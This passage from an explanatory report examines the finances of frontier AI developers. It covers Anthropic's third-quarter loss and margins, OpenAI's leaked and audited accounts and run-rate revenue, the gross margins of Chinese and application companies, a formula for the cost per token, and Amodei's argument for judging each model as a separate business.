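Anthropic gives two main reasons for its third-quarter loss, Rijo reports. About half of its compute bill, $5.0 billion, went on short-term deals, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. It also took the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

Without either one of these causes, Anthropic would have made a profit. Excluding the donation charge, its operating profit would have been about $1.4 billion. If compute had taken the same share of revenue as in the second quarter, it would have cost about $1.75 billion less, and Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.2 billion even with the donations. Headlines that blamed only the short-term compute therefore left out the donations. But compute matters more for judging the business, because it also explains why the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%.

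The filings contain no figure for "significantly more", but if short-term compute cost just 13% more than the same compute under long contracts, Anthropic could have saved about $570 million by paying the long-term price, enough to erase the loss. At a 50% premium, it could have saved $1.7 billion.

The real premium may well have been higher than 13%. As described earlier, short-term rents for new chips in November 2026 were about three times the rent an owner needs over five years. A cloud company that rents out chips for a few months has to find another customer afterwards, so it charges more. During a shortage it can also charge whatever the most eager buyer will pay.

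Anthropic was an eager buyer because its sales grew faster than the capacity it had reserved. Franzen reports that it has sometimes wanted more compute than cloud companies were willing to supply. A developer that runs short of chips has to turn customers away, slow down its service or take machines from research, and any of these could cost it more than a few months of high rents.

Anthropic expects to replace the expensive compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open under a programme called Anthropic Direct. According to Dina's summary, TechCrunch linked the weaker margins to deals with smaller cloud companies such as Britain's Nscale and thought the dip was probably temporary. That seems plausible, but margins may take a while to recover because one of the largest arrangements, a lease of chips made with Broadcom, will not start deliveries until 2027.

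The advantage of short-term compute is that Anthropic can stop paying for it soon after demand falls. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of first-half revenue, and many customers have made no long-term commitment to keep buying. The cheaper, longer contracts will improve Anthropic's margins if sales keep growing but leave it with larger fixed costs if sales fall.

### Whether Anthropic is profitable

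Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is already profitable. Its operations bring in cash, and he regards the notes behind the $80 billion loss as effectively converted. He also points out that the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. On those figures, it has used only about $10 billion of investors' money, much less than the reported losses suggest.

He is right to dismiss the net loss. The cash figures are weaker support, because they leave out share-based pay, include interest and benefit from favourable timing. Anthropic's cash reserves show that it can survive losses for a long time, but not that it makes a profit.

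Under standard accounting rules, Anthropic has had one profitable quarter in its history and has made an operating loss so far in 2026. The company told investors, "We expect our costs will increase over time and our losses will continue", although companies have legal reasons to include such warnings and often word them pessimistically.

A reasonable middle option is to exclude the donations but count pay in shares as a cost. By that measure, Anthropic made about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or 8% of revenue. Its reported second-quarter margin was also 8%, and would be higher by this measure if the reported costs included any donations. Revenue therefore covered all of Anthropic's running costs for half a year, including research on future models. That is a big change from 2025, but an 8% margin leaves little room for error when compute costs more than half of revenue.

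Some of the revenue is also at risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. For the first nine months, that share would be $1.7–2.3 billion, more than the operating loss for the period. Losing those customers would also reduce compute spending, so profit would fall by less than that. The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue.

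However, existing customers have been spending far more each year. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier now bring in about nine times as much revenue, even after accounting for those who left. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September. Growth this fast can make up for a lot of lost business, but it cannot continue for long.

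Revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic can break even at its present size, but Williams thinks it will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its compute commitments, which totaled about $895 billion by the time of the amendment. Revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

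Two much smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, published accounts before Anthropic did. Zhipu makes the GLM models, and MiniMax is known for its chat and video apps. Both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their listing prospectuses cover periods in 2025, so the figures are older than Anthropic's latest.

Zhipu had a net loss of 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan (about $27 million) in the first half of 2025. MiniMax had a net loss of $512 million on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025. Both net losses include charges similar to Anthropic's, because the companies had issued special shares to investors and had to record a loss when those shares rose in value. Excluding these charges, share-based pay and a few other items, Zhipu lost 1.75 billion yuan and MiniMax lost $186 million.

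Zhipu's adjusted loss was about $920 for every $100 of revenue, and MiniMax's was about $350. Anthropic's operating loss was $772 for every $100 of revenue in 2024, when its revenue was also in the hundreds of millions or less. The measures differ slightly, but the losses are probably large for the same reason, which is that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it. Anthropic shrank its loss relative to revenue by increasing revenue more than 40-fold in two years, but the Chinese companies' accounts do not show that a smaller developer can do the same.

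Zhipu and MiniMax have different gross margins because they sell different things. Zhipu's gross margin was about 50%. Most of its revenue came from installing models on its customers' computers, so the customers pay for inference. MiniMax earned most of its revenue from apps it runs itself, and its gross margin was about 23%. Zhipu's higher gross margin did not bring it closer to an overall profit, because it spent several times its revenue on research.

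### xAI within SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, so xAI's costs and revenue now appear in the accounts of a listed company. Those accounts also cover the rocket business and the Starlink satellite internet service, so the group's total profit or loss is a poor measure of Grok's finances.

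Even the AI business on its own combines several layers of the AI economy. It includes the social network X, which sells advertising and subscriptions, and it rents computers to Anthropic, a competitor. Agreements with xAI could supply Anthropic with up to $84.5 billion of computing capacity through 2029, according to Dina. This rent could therefore make the AI business look healthier even if Grok attracted no new users.

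The comparison with Anthropic is also difficult because xAI built its own large data centres instead of mostly renting. Tully contrasts Anthropic's tiny capital expenditure with SpaceX's, which is growing rapidly. A large cash outflow at SpaceX could come from rockets, from training Grok, or from building data centres that will earn rent for years.

### Why Google's and Meta's models have no profit figure

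Google and Meta also train frontier models, but neither publishes a profit or loss for them. Even to calculate one privately, Google would have to decide how much of its advertising revenue to attribute to Gemini, because most people who use the model in its search engine pay nothing. It could not determine the right amount from sales to outside customers.

The costs are hard to separate too, because Alphabet has counted model development among its group-wide costs. Gemini's apparent profit would also depend on what Google charged its model developers to use its chips. Gemini would look much less profitable if Google charged them market rent than if it charged only what the chips cost to make and run.

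Meta has long reported results for only two divisions, its apps (such as Facebook and Instagram) and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. Most of its work on AI models supports the apps, which earn so much from advertising that their division could pay for a very expensive model and still report a healthy profit. If Meta stopped training its own models, its costs would fall immediately, but its advertising business might not suffer until later.

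## What leaks and investor reports show about private companies

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI has delayed its stock-market listing until 2027, so it has not published a prospectus like Anthropic's. Outsiders know about its finances from leaked accounts and from figures it gave to investors. OpenAI is losing much more than Anthropic, with an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. There is less evidence about application companies, but some of the best known have had low or negative gross margins.

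### OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025

The strongest evidence is the audited accounts that Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The table's figures come from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), published in June.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | $100 |
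| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | $57 |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $147 |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $44 |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $12 |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | $160 |

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of what OpenAI sold, probably mostly inference. It grew more slowly than sales, so the gross margin rose from 28% to 43%. Gross profit rose by $4.5 billion, but sales and marketing costs rose by $4.6 billion. Excluding research spending, OpenAI lost about $1.0 billion in 2024 and $1.7 billion in 2025.

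OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, down from $3.37 in 2024. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, writes that the company had $1.60 in expenses for every dollar it took in, but that figure is its loss per dollar of revenue.

The research firm Sacra estimates that OpenAI had a gross margin of 33% and inference costs of $8.4 billion in 2025. The audited margin is ten points higher, and the audited cost of revenue is $0.9 billion lower than Sacra's figure for inference alone. If both sets of numbers are right, OpenAI must have recorded at least $0.9 billion of inference under other headings, such as research or marketing. Perplexity did something similar with the cost of serving its free users.

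OpenAI's auditors would have seen how the company divides its computing bill between paying customers, free users and research, but Zitron's summary has only the total for each heading. Although the audit makes those totals reliable, outsiders can't check the division behind them, so the 43% margin may overstate how profitable the business is.

### Why one year produced losses from $8 billion to $60 billion

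Press reports have put OpenAI's loss for 2025 at $8 billion, $20.9 billion, $38.5 billion and $60.4 billion. The table connects the last three.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −$20.92 billion |
| Rise in value of convertible interests and warrants | −$41.55 billion |
| Interest and other items, by subtraction | +$2.12 billion |
| Net loss of the whole group | −$60.35 billion |
| Part of the loss that belongs to other owners | +$21.82 billion |
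| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | −$38.53 billion |

OpenAI's $41.55 billion charge arose in much the same way as the one in Anthropic's accounts. OpenAI's investors held convertible interests instead of ordinary shares until the company became a public benefit corporation in 2025 (赵, 2026, *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*). People close to the company told the Financial Times they do not expect the charge to recur.

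The next step down, from $60.35 billion to $38.53 billion, divides the loss among owners without reducing it. This is a normal part of group accounts, though Zitron describes it as "removing" costs and finds its meaning unclear. If a parent owns 60% of a business that loses $100, the group reports the full $100 loss, then assigns $60 to the parent's shareholders and $40 to the other owners.

Headlines reported that OpenAI's losses rose almost eightfold, from $5.09 billion in 2024 to $38.53 billion. Most of that rise comes from the revaluation. The company's operating loss grew 2.4 times, while its revenue grew 3.5 times.

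The $8 billion figure is the most misleading of the four. The operating loss of $20.92 billion already excludes the revaluation, yet TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) presents $8 billion as the loss without the revaluation, and as a better reflection of the underlying business. 赵 reports that the $8 billion also leaves out other non-cash items, including pay in shares and computing that OpenAI paid for with credits from Microsoft. Getting from $20.92 billion to $8 billion means ignoring about $13 billion of operating costs, or assigning some of them to other owners. The credits saved OpenAI cash in 2025, but it will need money for the same computing once they run out.

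An earlier leaked forecast seems to have used a similar measure. In mid-2025 OpenAI told investors to expect a net loss of $9 billion that year, on revenue of $13 billion and spending of about $22 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The revenue forecast was almost exactly right, but audited costs were $34 billion. If the forecast left out the same non-cash costs as the $8 billion figure, it was accurate by that measure. As a forecast of the audited net loss, it was off by more than $50 billion.

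### Losses and cash in 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, according to 金融界's *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元环比增18%，被Anthropic营收反超且亏损持续扩大* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. It then rose by almost 50% in the third quarter. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that the adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150% to 109%.

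The adjusted loss excludes share-based pay. With that pay included, the third-quarter operating loss was about $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). If the two figures differ in no other way, share-based pay cost $2.6 billion, or 26% of revenue.

OpenAI's adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion between the second and third quarters while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion, or about $1.24 of extra cost for each extra dollar of revenue. Anthropic's adjusted costs rose by a little under a dollar for each extra dollar of revenue in the same period, though its adjustments also exclude donations. OpenAI's losses will keep growing in dollars until its costs rise by less than its revenue.

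The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's faster growth to new models, a focus on AI agents and "aggressive price cuts". Edwards had suggested in June that OpenAI might approach profitability by raising prices or cutting research and marketing. Lower prices can still help if they attract enough extra work, but each unit of that work then leaves less money for research.

Several news organisations reported parts of OpenAI's third-quarter results, including The Information in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and their numbers are consistent. However, all the reports trace back to what OpenAI told its investors, so their agreement confirms what the company said without independently verifying its books. OpenAI was also trying to raise money at the time, which gave it a reason to choose flattering measures.

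OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, Dina reports, about 80% more than it had forecast, which implies an earlier figure of around $25 billion. The new forecast averages about $11 billion a quarter, close to OpenAI's adjusted operating losses, so its cash flow is not reassuring in the way Anthropic's is.

OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will rise from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, and that it will burn $40 billion in cash in 2027. If cash burn is spending minus revenue, total spending would rise from $80 billion to $145 billion, or about 93 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. To meet this forecast, OpenAI would have to triple its revenue and spend much less for each extra dollar of revenue than it did in the third quarter.

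Even then, the burn might not keep falling. A July presentation to investors put negative free cash flow at $278 billion for 2026–2030. If that total still holds, the $85 billion expected for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for the following three years, or about $64 billion a year. OpenAI's spending forecasts also seem to warrant more caution than its revenue forecasts, since it predicted its 2025 revenue well but greatly underestimated its 2026 cash burn.

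OpenAI had about $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and completed a $122 billion funding round early in 2026, according to 赵. Those sums would cover its expected cash burn for 2026 and 2027 if investors deliver the whole round in cash. After that, it would need new investors, loans or much better results.

### Why OpenAI loses more than Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had similar losses relative to revenue in 2025, with OpenAI losing $160 for every $100 of revenue and Anthropic losing $176. The table compares an average quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026, counting stock-based pay as a cost for both.

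| | OpenAI, 2025 average | OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 average | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.3 billion | $10.0 billion | $1.1 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating costs | $8.5 billion | $23.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $5.2 billion | $13.5 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Loss per $100 of revenue | $160 | $135 | $176 | $3 |

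OpenAI's quarterly costs grew by $15.0 billion and Anthropic's by $14.4 billion, but Anthropic added $15.8 billion of quarterly revenue while OpenAI added $6.7 billion. Anthropic closed the gap even though its costs increased more than fivefold, because its sales grew faster.

A common explanation for OpenAI's losses is the cost of serving its free users. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of whom pay, according to TechSpot, so it has about 17 free users for each subscriber. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is just over $1 a year for each free user.

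The 2025 accounts limit how much of the operating loss can be attributed to free users. The table shows what the loss would have been with one kind of cost removed and revenue unchanged.

| Cost removed | Operating loss for 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | $20.9 billion |
| All sales and marketing | $15.2 billion |
| All cost of revenue, for paying and free users | $13.4 billion |
| All research and development | $1.7 billion |

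Even if OpenAI's entire cost of revenue had gone on free users, removing them would still have left a loss of $13.4 billion. The actual saving would be smaller, unless OpenAI recorded a lot of free use as research or marketing. Outside models do not separate free users from paying ones either, and Epoch AI, for example, estimates a single inference cost for both. Many future subscribers also start as free users, so OpenAI could lose revenue by turning them away.

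Free users may still help explain why OpenAI's costs are higher than Anthropic's relative to sales. OpenAI's cost of revenue was $57 for every $100 of sales in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill on serving customers, or at most about $18 for every $100 of sales. The periods differ, and OpenAI's figure may include costs other than compute. But a gap this wide suggests that OpenAI has much more unpaid use, charges less for similar work, or both.

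Research accounts for far more of OpenAI's loss in dollars, but it does not explain why OpenAI loses more than Anthropic, which also spends most of its compute budget on research. The companies differ in how much revenue they have to pay for it. OpenAI's research costs of $19.18 billion in 2025 exceeded its revenue, while the same bill would take only 28% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

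Customer mix best explains the difference in revenue. 金融界 attributes OpenAI's loss of ground in early 2026 to slower growth in ChatGPT users and the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, so it earns more when customers use its models more. A ChatGPT subscriber pays the same monthly fee regardless of use.

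OpenAI's recent results are consistent with this explanation. According to Landymore, its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses now account for most of its sales. Its adjusted margin also improved in the third quarter. But OpenAI released new models and cut prices in the same period, and the reported figures do not separate profit on business customers from profit on consumers. Some business customers also pay a fixed fee, so a shift towards them does not guarantee that revenue will rise with use.

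### How $50 billion a year became $70 billion

In September 2026, news organisations reported that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was approaching $70 billion. A month later the figure was about $50 billion, though OpenAI had not lost any customers. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI had adjusted the higher figure to resemble Anthropic's accounting because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

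The table shows how many different answers there were in late 2026 to the question of what OpenAI earned in a year.

| Measure of OpenAI's annual revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Audited revenue for 2025 | $13 billion |
| Forecast revenue for 2026 | $35 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 multiplied by 4 | $40 billion |
| September 2026 run-rate | $50 billion |
| September 2026 run-rate, adjusted to resemble Anthropic's method | $70 billion |

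When a company is growing, its run-rate is higher than its actual revenue. OpenAI started 2026 with a run-rate of $20 billion, about 50% more than its revenue over the previous twelve months. A run-rate can be useful for judging the current size of a business, but it is misleading when readers compare it with a full year's costs or assume that the best month will repeat.

September looks unusually strong. A run-rate of $50 billion means revenue of about $4.2 billion in that month, which leaves $5.8 billion for July and August together. September's revenue would have been over 40% above the average of the two previous months. OpenAI's $35 billion forecast for the year leaves about $12.6 billion for the last quarter, or $4.2 billion a month, which implies almost no growth after September. The forecast may be cautious, or September may have included sales that OpenAI did not expect to repeat.

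Anthropic's run-rate was a better guide to its actual revenue. The run-rate passed $65 billion in July, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, which carries a Reuters report. Actual third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Reuters' sources also expected the run-rate to reach $100 billion by the end of 2026, which would require December revenue to be 47% higher than the third-quarter monthly average.

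The remaining $20 billion of OpenAI's discrepancy comes from sales through partners. Anthropic counts these sales in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Both methods can comply with American accounting rules. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that the choice depends on how each company sees its role, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

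An ordinary marketplace fee is too small to explain the gap. Anthropic pays its partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to KSL. At that rate, OpenAI's partners would have to sell $125 billion of its products a year for their cut to account for the extra $20 billion, and $125 billion is far more than the company's total revenue by either method.

OpenAI must therefore leave out most of the value of some partner sales, perhaps because a cloud company sells OpenAI's models as part of its own service and pays OpenAI a royalty. At a 20% royalty, for example, $25 billion of sales would add $5 billion to OpenAI's revenue, and counting those sales in full would add another $20 billion. Mills's account fits this pattern. The Reuters report instead describes OpenAI as leaving out sales through partners such as Amazon and Google altogether. Without the contracts, outsiders cannot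 tell which description is right or whether the $70 billion was a fair conversion.

Anthropic's method would make OpenAI's loss look smaller relative to its revenue. If the method raised OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion as its run-rate, that revenue would rise from $10 billion to $14 billion, and the partners' share would add the same $4 billion to its costs. Its operating loss would still be $13.5 billion, but would fall from 135% of revenue to 96%.

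Anthropic's figures are easier to convert to the other method. About half of its revenue came through partners in 2025. If that was still true in the third quarter of 2026, subtracting a 16% cut from partner sales would reduce its revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.6 billion. Anthropic would still have been well ahead of OpenAI, so the accounting difference explains only part of its lead.

### What application companies keep from each sale

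Unlike OpenAI, companies that build on other firms' models can avoid most of the cost of training, but the prices they pay for inference include the model developer's gross profit.

Cursor's leaked accounts for the quarter to January 2026 are the clearest example. The company had a shortfall of $31 for every $100 of revenue. Free users accounted for only $8 of that, so most of the shortfall came from paying users. These figures cover a single quarter almost a year ago, and changes in prices or choice of model could have improved the margin since.

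Free and trial users made much more difference at Perplexity, which booked about $33 million of the cost of serving them as research in 2024. Counting that money as a cost of revenue turns its 60% gross margin negative, so Perplexity could make money on its subscribers while losing money on its users as a whole. It also implies that revenue for the year was less than about $55 million.

The best survey evidence comes from the investment firm Bessemer's *State of AI 2025*, which looked at about 20 AI start-ups in two groups. The ten "Supernovas", which grew fastest, had an average gross margin of about 25%, leaving $25 from each $100 of sales to pay for engineers, marketing and other operating expenses. The "Shooting Stars" averaged about 60%, close to the 66% that Microsoft earns on its cloud products.

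The Supernovas' average is a poor guide to application companies in general. Companies sometimes grow fast because they charge too little, which may be why the fastest growers had much lower margins than the other group. If some companies in either group left out the cost of free users, as Perplexity did, their true margins would be lower than reported. The survey covered so few companies, and the gap between the groups was so wide, that no single margin figure from it can represent the whole application layer.

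### How heavy users turn a margin negative

Many AI products charge a fixed monthly fee, but their costs rise with every request. Traditional software companies could safely offer such plans because an extra hour of use cost them almost nothing. A coding agent that works on a large program for hours can use far more tokens than a person who asks a few questions a day.

Suppose a coding tool has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Most use it lightly, but five run it almost constantly.

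| Type of user | Number | Revenue | Model cost per user | Total model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 80 | $1,600 | $5 | $400 |
| Regular | 15 | $300 | $20 | $300 |
| Heavy | 5 | $100 | $300 | $1,500 |
| All | 100 | $2,000 | $22 | $2,200 |

The company has a gross margin of −10%, even though it makes a healthy profit on 80 of its 100 customers. Without the five heavy users, its margin would be 63%. An unlimited plan tends to attract the customers who cost the most to serve. If a rival introduced usage limits and five of its heaviest users switched to this company, the margin would fall to −76%.

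The problem can be much worse when someone uses an expensive plan heavily. TechSpot reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000 if someone used it fully. Few people do, so this is closer to a maximum than a typical cost. But if OpenAI had $150 left from each of its other subscribers after paying for inference, it would need 92 of them to cover the loss on one such user.

A company can limit heavy use or charge extra for it. If the coding tool capped each person's use at $100 of model costs, its total costs would fall to $1,200 and its margin would rise to 40%. But the five heavy users may value the product most, and they could move to a competitor with a more generous plan.

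That competitor may be the developer that supplies the model. Barclays estimates that a developer spends $35–40 on inference for every $100 of revenue, so tokens that cost the coding tool $2,200 would cost the developer about $770–880. With the same 100 customers paying $20 each, the developer would have a gross margin of 56–62%, compared with −10% for the coding tool. The developer still has to pay for training, but it can offer usage limits that the companies buying its tokens cannot afford to match. Companies like Cursor face this competition from both Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and OpenAI, which sells Codex.

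An application company can reduce its costs by using an open-weight model or training its own, though training brings back some of the upfront cost it avoided by buying from a developer. The company can also wait for token prices to fall. If tokens became 30% cheaper, the coding tool's margin would rise from −10% to 23%. The gain would disappear if customers used about 43% more tokens in response, which is plausible when agents can take on longer tasks.

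Customer-service products can avoid the problem of flat fees by charging for each case they resolve. Their margin then depends on how often the AI succeeds. Suppose a company charges $1 for each resolved case and spends $0.30 on every attempt. If the AI resolves 60% of cases, the company spends $0.50 for each dollar it earns, a gross margin of 50%. If the AI resolves only 30%, the company spends as much as it earns, and its gross margin is zero. A better model that costs more to run can still make such a company profitable if it raises the success rate by a larger percentage than the cost of each attempt.

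## Whether a model earns back what it cost to train

A frontier developer can lose money by charging customers less than its models cost to run, or by making a profit from running them but spending more than that profit on training the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic both take in more from customers than they spend on inference, but whether the surplus covers the cost of training is less clear. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably did not earn back its development cost in its four months as the company's main model, but Anthropic's accounts for 2026 suggest that its earlier research earned back its cost quickly.

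### What a million tokens cost to produce

Developers charge for much of their models' use by the token, so analysts compare the price of a million tokens with the cost of producing them. That cost depends on the hourly cost of a chip (H), the number of tokens it can produce per second when fully busy (s), and the share of that capacity that customers use (b):

Cost per million tokens = H × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × s × b)

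Suppose a developer rents a new NVIDIA chip for $3.60 an hour, the break-even rent calculated earlier. If the chip can produce 1,000 tokens a second and customers use half of its capacity, it produces 1.8 million tokens an hour, which cost $2.00 per million. The speed and the share of capacity used are invented, because developers rarely publish theirs. The table shows the cost for different speeds and shares, compared with a price of $10 per million, which Sacra's *Anthropic* gives as the list price for text written by Sonnet 5.5.

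| Hourly cost of chip | Tokens per second | Share of capacity used | Cost per million tokens | Gross margin at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.60 | 1,000 | 100% | $1.00 | 90% |
| $3.60 | 1,000 | 50% | $2.00 | 80% |
| $3.60 | 250 | 50% | $8.00 | 20% |
| $10.85 | 1,000 | 50% | $6.03 | 40% |
| $10.85 | 250 | 50% | $24.11 | −141% |

The same price can therefore give a very high margin or a heavy loss. Large models produce fewer tokens per second than small ones on the same chip. An operator can raise a chip's total output by serving more users at once, but each user then waits longer for an answer. Better chips and software also raise output. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute handled about 1.8 times as much work. If the price of a unit of compute stayed the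 same, the cost of a given amount of work fell by over 40%.

The example leaves out the text a model reads. Reading costs less per token than writing because a chip can process many input tokens at once but has to generate an answer one token at a time. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5, a fifth of the output price. But a coding agent may read far more than it writes. If it reads 20 tokens for each one it writes, input makes up $40 of every $50 on the bill, before any discount for text the model has already processed.

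Outsiders cannot apply the formula to Anthropic because its prospectus gives no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. They want the SEC to require these figures, as it already requires oil companies to publish their average price and production cost per barrel. They also want a common definition of a token, because without one, comparing companies' costs per token would mean little.

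The newsletter TheWhiteBox argues that AI companies have no margin problem, because a company that sells tokens can price each one above its cost. That works only if customers will pay the higher price instead of switching to a rival, and it does not work for flat monthly subscriptions.

### Why estimates of gross margin differ so much

Using company accounts avoids having to guess a chip's speed, but not all accounts include the same costs. OpenAI's audited gross margin for 2025 was 43%. Dina cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's was above 80% by September 2026, before subtracting training costs or the revenue it shares with partners such as Amazon.

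The 80% figure is consistent with Anthropic's later filings. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 18% of its revenue on compute for serving customers, which leaves a margin of at least 82% if compute is the only direct cost. Also counting the partners' 16% cut of the sales they make would lower the margin by about seven points.

Before the accounts came out, PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That now looks too low, because a 44% margin means direct costs of 56% of revenue, and Anthropic's entire compute bill, including research, was only 48% of revenue that quarter. The estimate could be right only if PitchBook counted large costs other than compute.

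Anthropic's margin has probably improved a great deal too. Epoch AI reports that in December 2025 the company projected a gross margin of around 40%, close to OpenAI's for that year. Some of the difference between 43% and 80% therefore comes from comparing different years.

### How free users change OpenAI's margin

OpenAI's margin also depends on where it records the cost of serving free users. Epoch AI cites a report by The Information that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, out of more than $8 billion in total. The table applies three definitions of direct cost to OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. The figure for all users is Epoch AI's estimate.

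| What counts as a direct cost | Amount | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Cost of revenue in the audited accounts | $7.5 billion | 43% |
| Inference for all users | $8.8 billion | 33% |

The leaked accounts contain conflicting clues about what the middle figure covers. OpenAI reportedly gives Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the rate. Companies normally count such payments as a cost of revenue, and for 2025 they would come to about $2.6 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion spent on inference for paying users gives $7.1 billion, which is close to the audited total and leaves little for free users' inference. That cost would then have to be recorded elsewhere, most likely in the $5.73 billion that OpenAI reported as sales and marketing.

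But Zitron reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of compute, accounted for only $527 million of the sales and marketing costs and $6.05 billion of the cost of revenue. If OpenAI counts free use as a marketing cost, other suppliers must have handled most of it. If OpenAI counts it in the cost of revenue instead, the payments to Microsoft must be smaller than 20% or recorded elsewhere.

The 66% margin is the best guide to whether OpenAI makes money on a typical paying customer, and the 33% margin is a better guide to whether ChatGPT as a whole covers its running costs. OpenAI can reasonably treat free use as a kind of advertising, but it has to pay for the chips either way. All three margins are positive, so revenue covered the cost of inference in 2025 even with free users included.

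### Amodei's case for judging each model separately

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025 that a developer's yearly accounts obscure how profitable its models are. He treats each model as a small company that pays for its training once and then earns revenue from the customers who use it.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $3 billion the next year, after inference costs. The model has made a profit of $2 billion. But the developer spends $5 billion that same year training a successor, so it reports a loss of $2 billion for the year.

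More generally, suppose last year's model cost C to train, each dollar of training brings in m dollars after inference, and the training budget grows by a factor of g each year. Leaving out other costs, the developer's result for the year is:

Result = m × C − g × C = (m − g) × C

Each model is profitable if m is above 1, but the company is profitable only if m is above g. In the example, m is 3 and g is 5. The table shows what could happen in the third year.

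| Year | Brought in by last year's model | Spent on next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $3 billion | $5 billion | −$2 billion |
| 3, training budget grows fivefold again | $15 billion | $25 billion | −$10 billion |
| 3, training budget stops growing | $15 billion | $5 billion | +$10 billion |
| 3, budget stops growing and the new model disappoints | $4 billion | $5 billion | −$1 billion |

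After the same history of losses, a company can make a large profit or another loss, depending on how well its latest and most expensive model sells. Amodei accepts this risk. If progress stopped, he expects the business would take a one-time loss on a model that brought in too little, which he calls an overhang, and then return to its earlier size. Dubach quotes him on this in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* and asks whether returns will hold up as training costs rise from $100 million to $10 billion.

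Amodei gives the example of a model that costs $100 million to train and generates $200 million in revenue, followed by models that each cost about ten times as much as the last. Whether the first model makes a profit depends on the cost of inference. An 80% gross margin would leave $160 million, enough to cover training, but OpenAI's 43% margin would leave $86 million, a loss of $14 million.

### Epoch AI's test of GPT-5

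Epoch AI tested the argument on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue or costs for single models, so the researchers counted everything the company sold during those four months, including ChatGPT subscriptions and older models. The table shows their estimates, which they revised in March 2026.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
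| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference for free and paying users | −$4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff who run and support the models | −$1 billion |
| Sales and marketing, without free users' inference | −$0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −$0.2 billion |
| Operating result before research | About zero |

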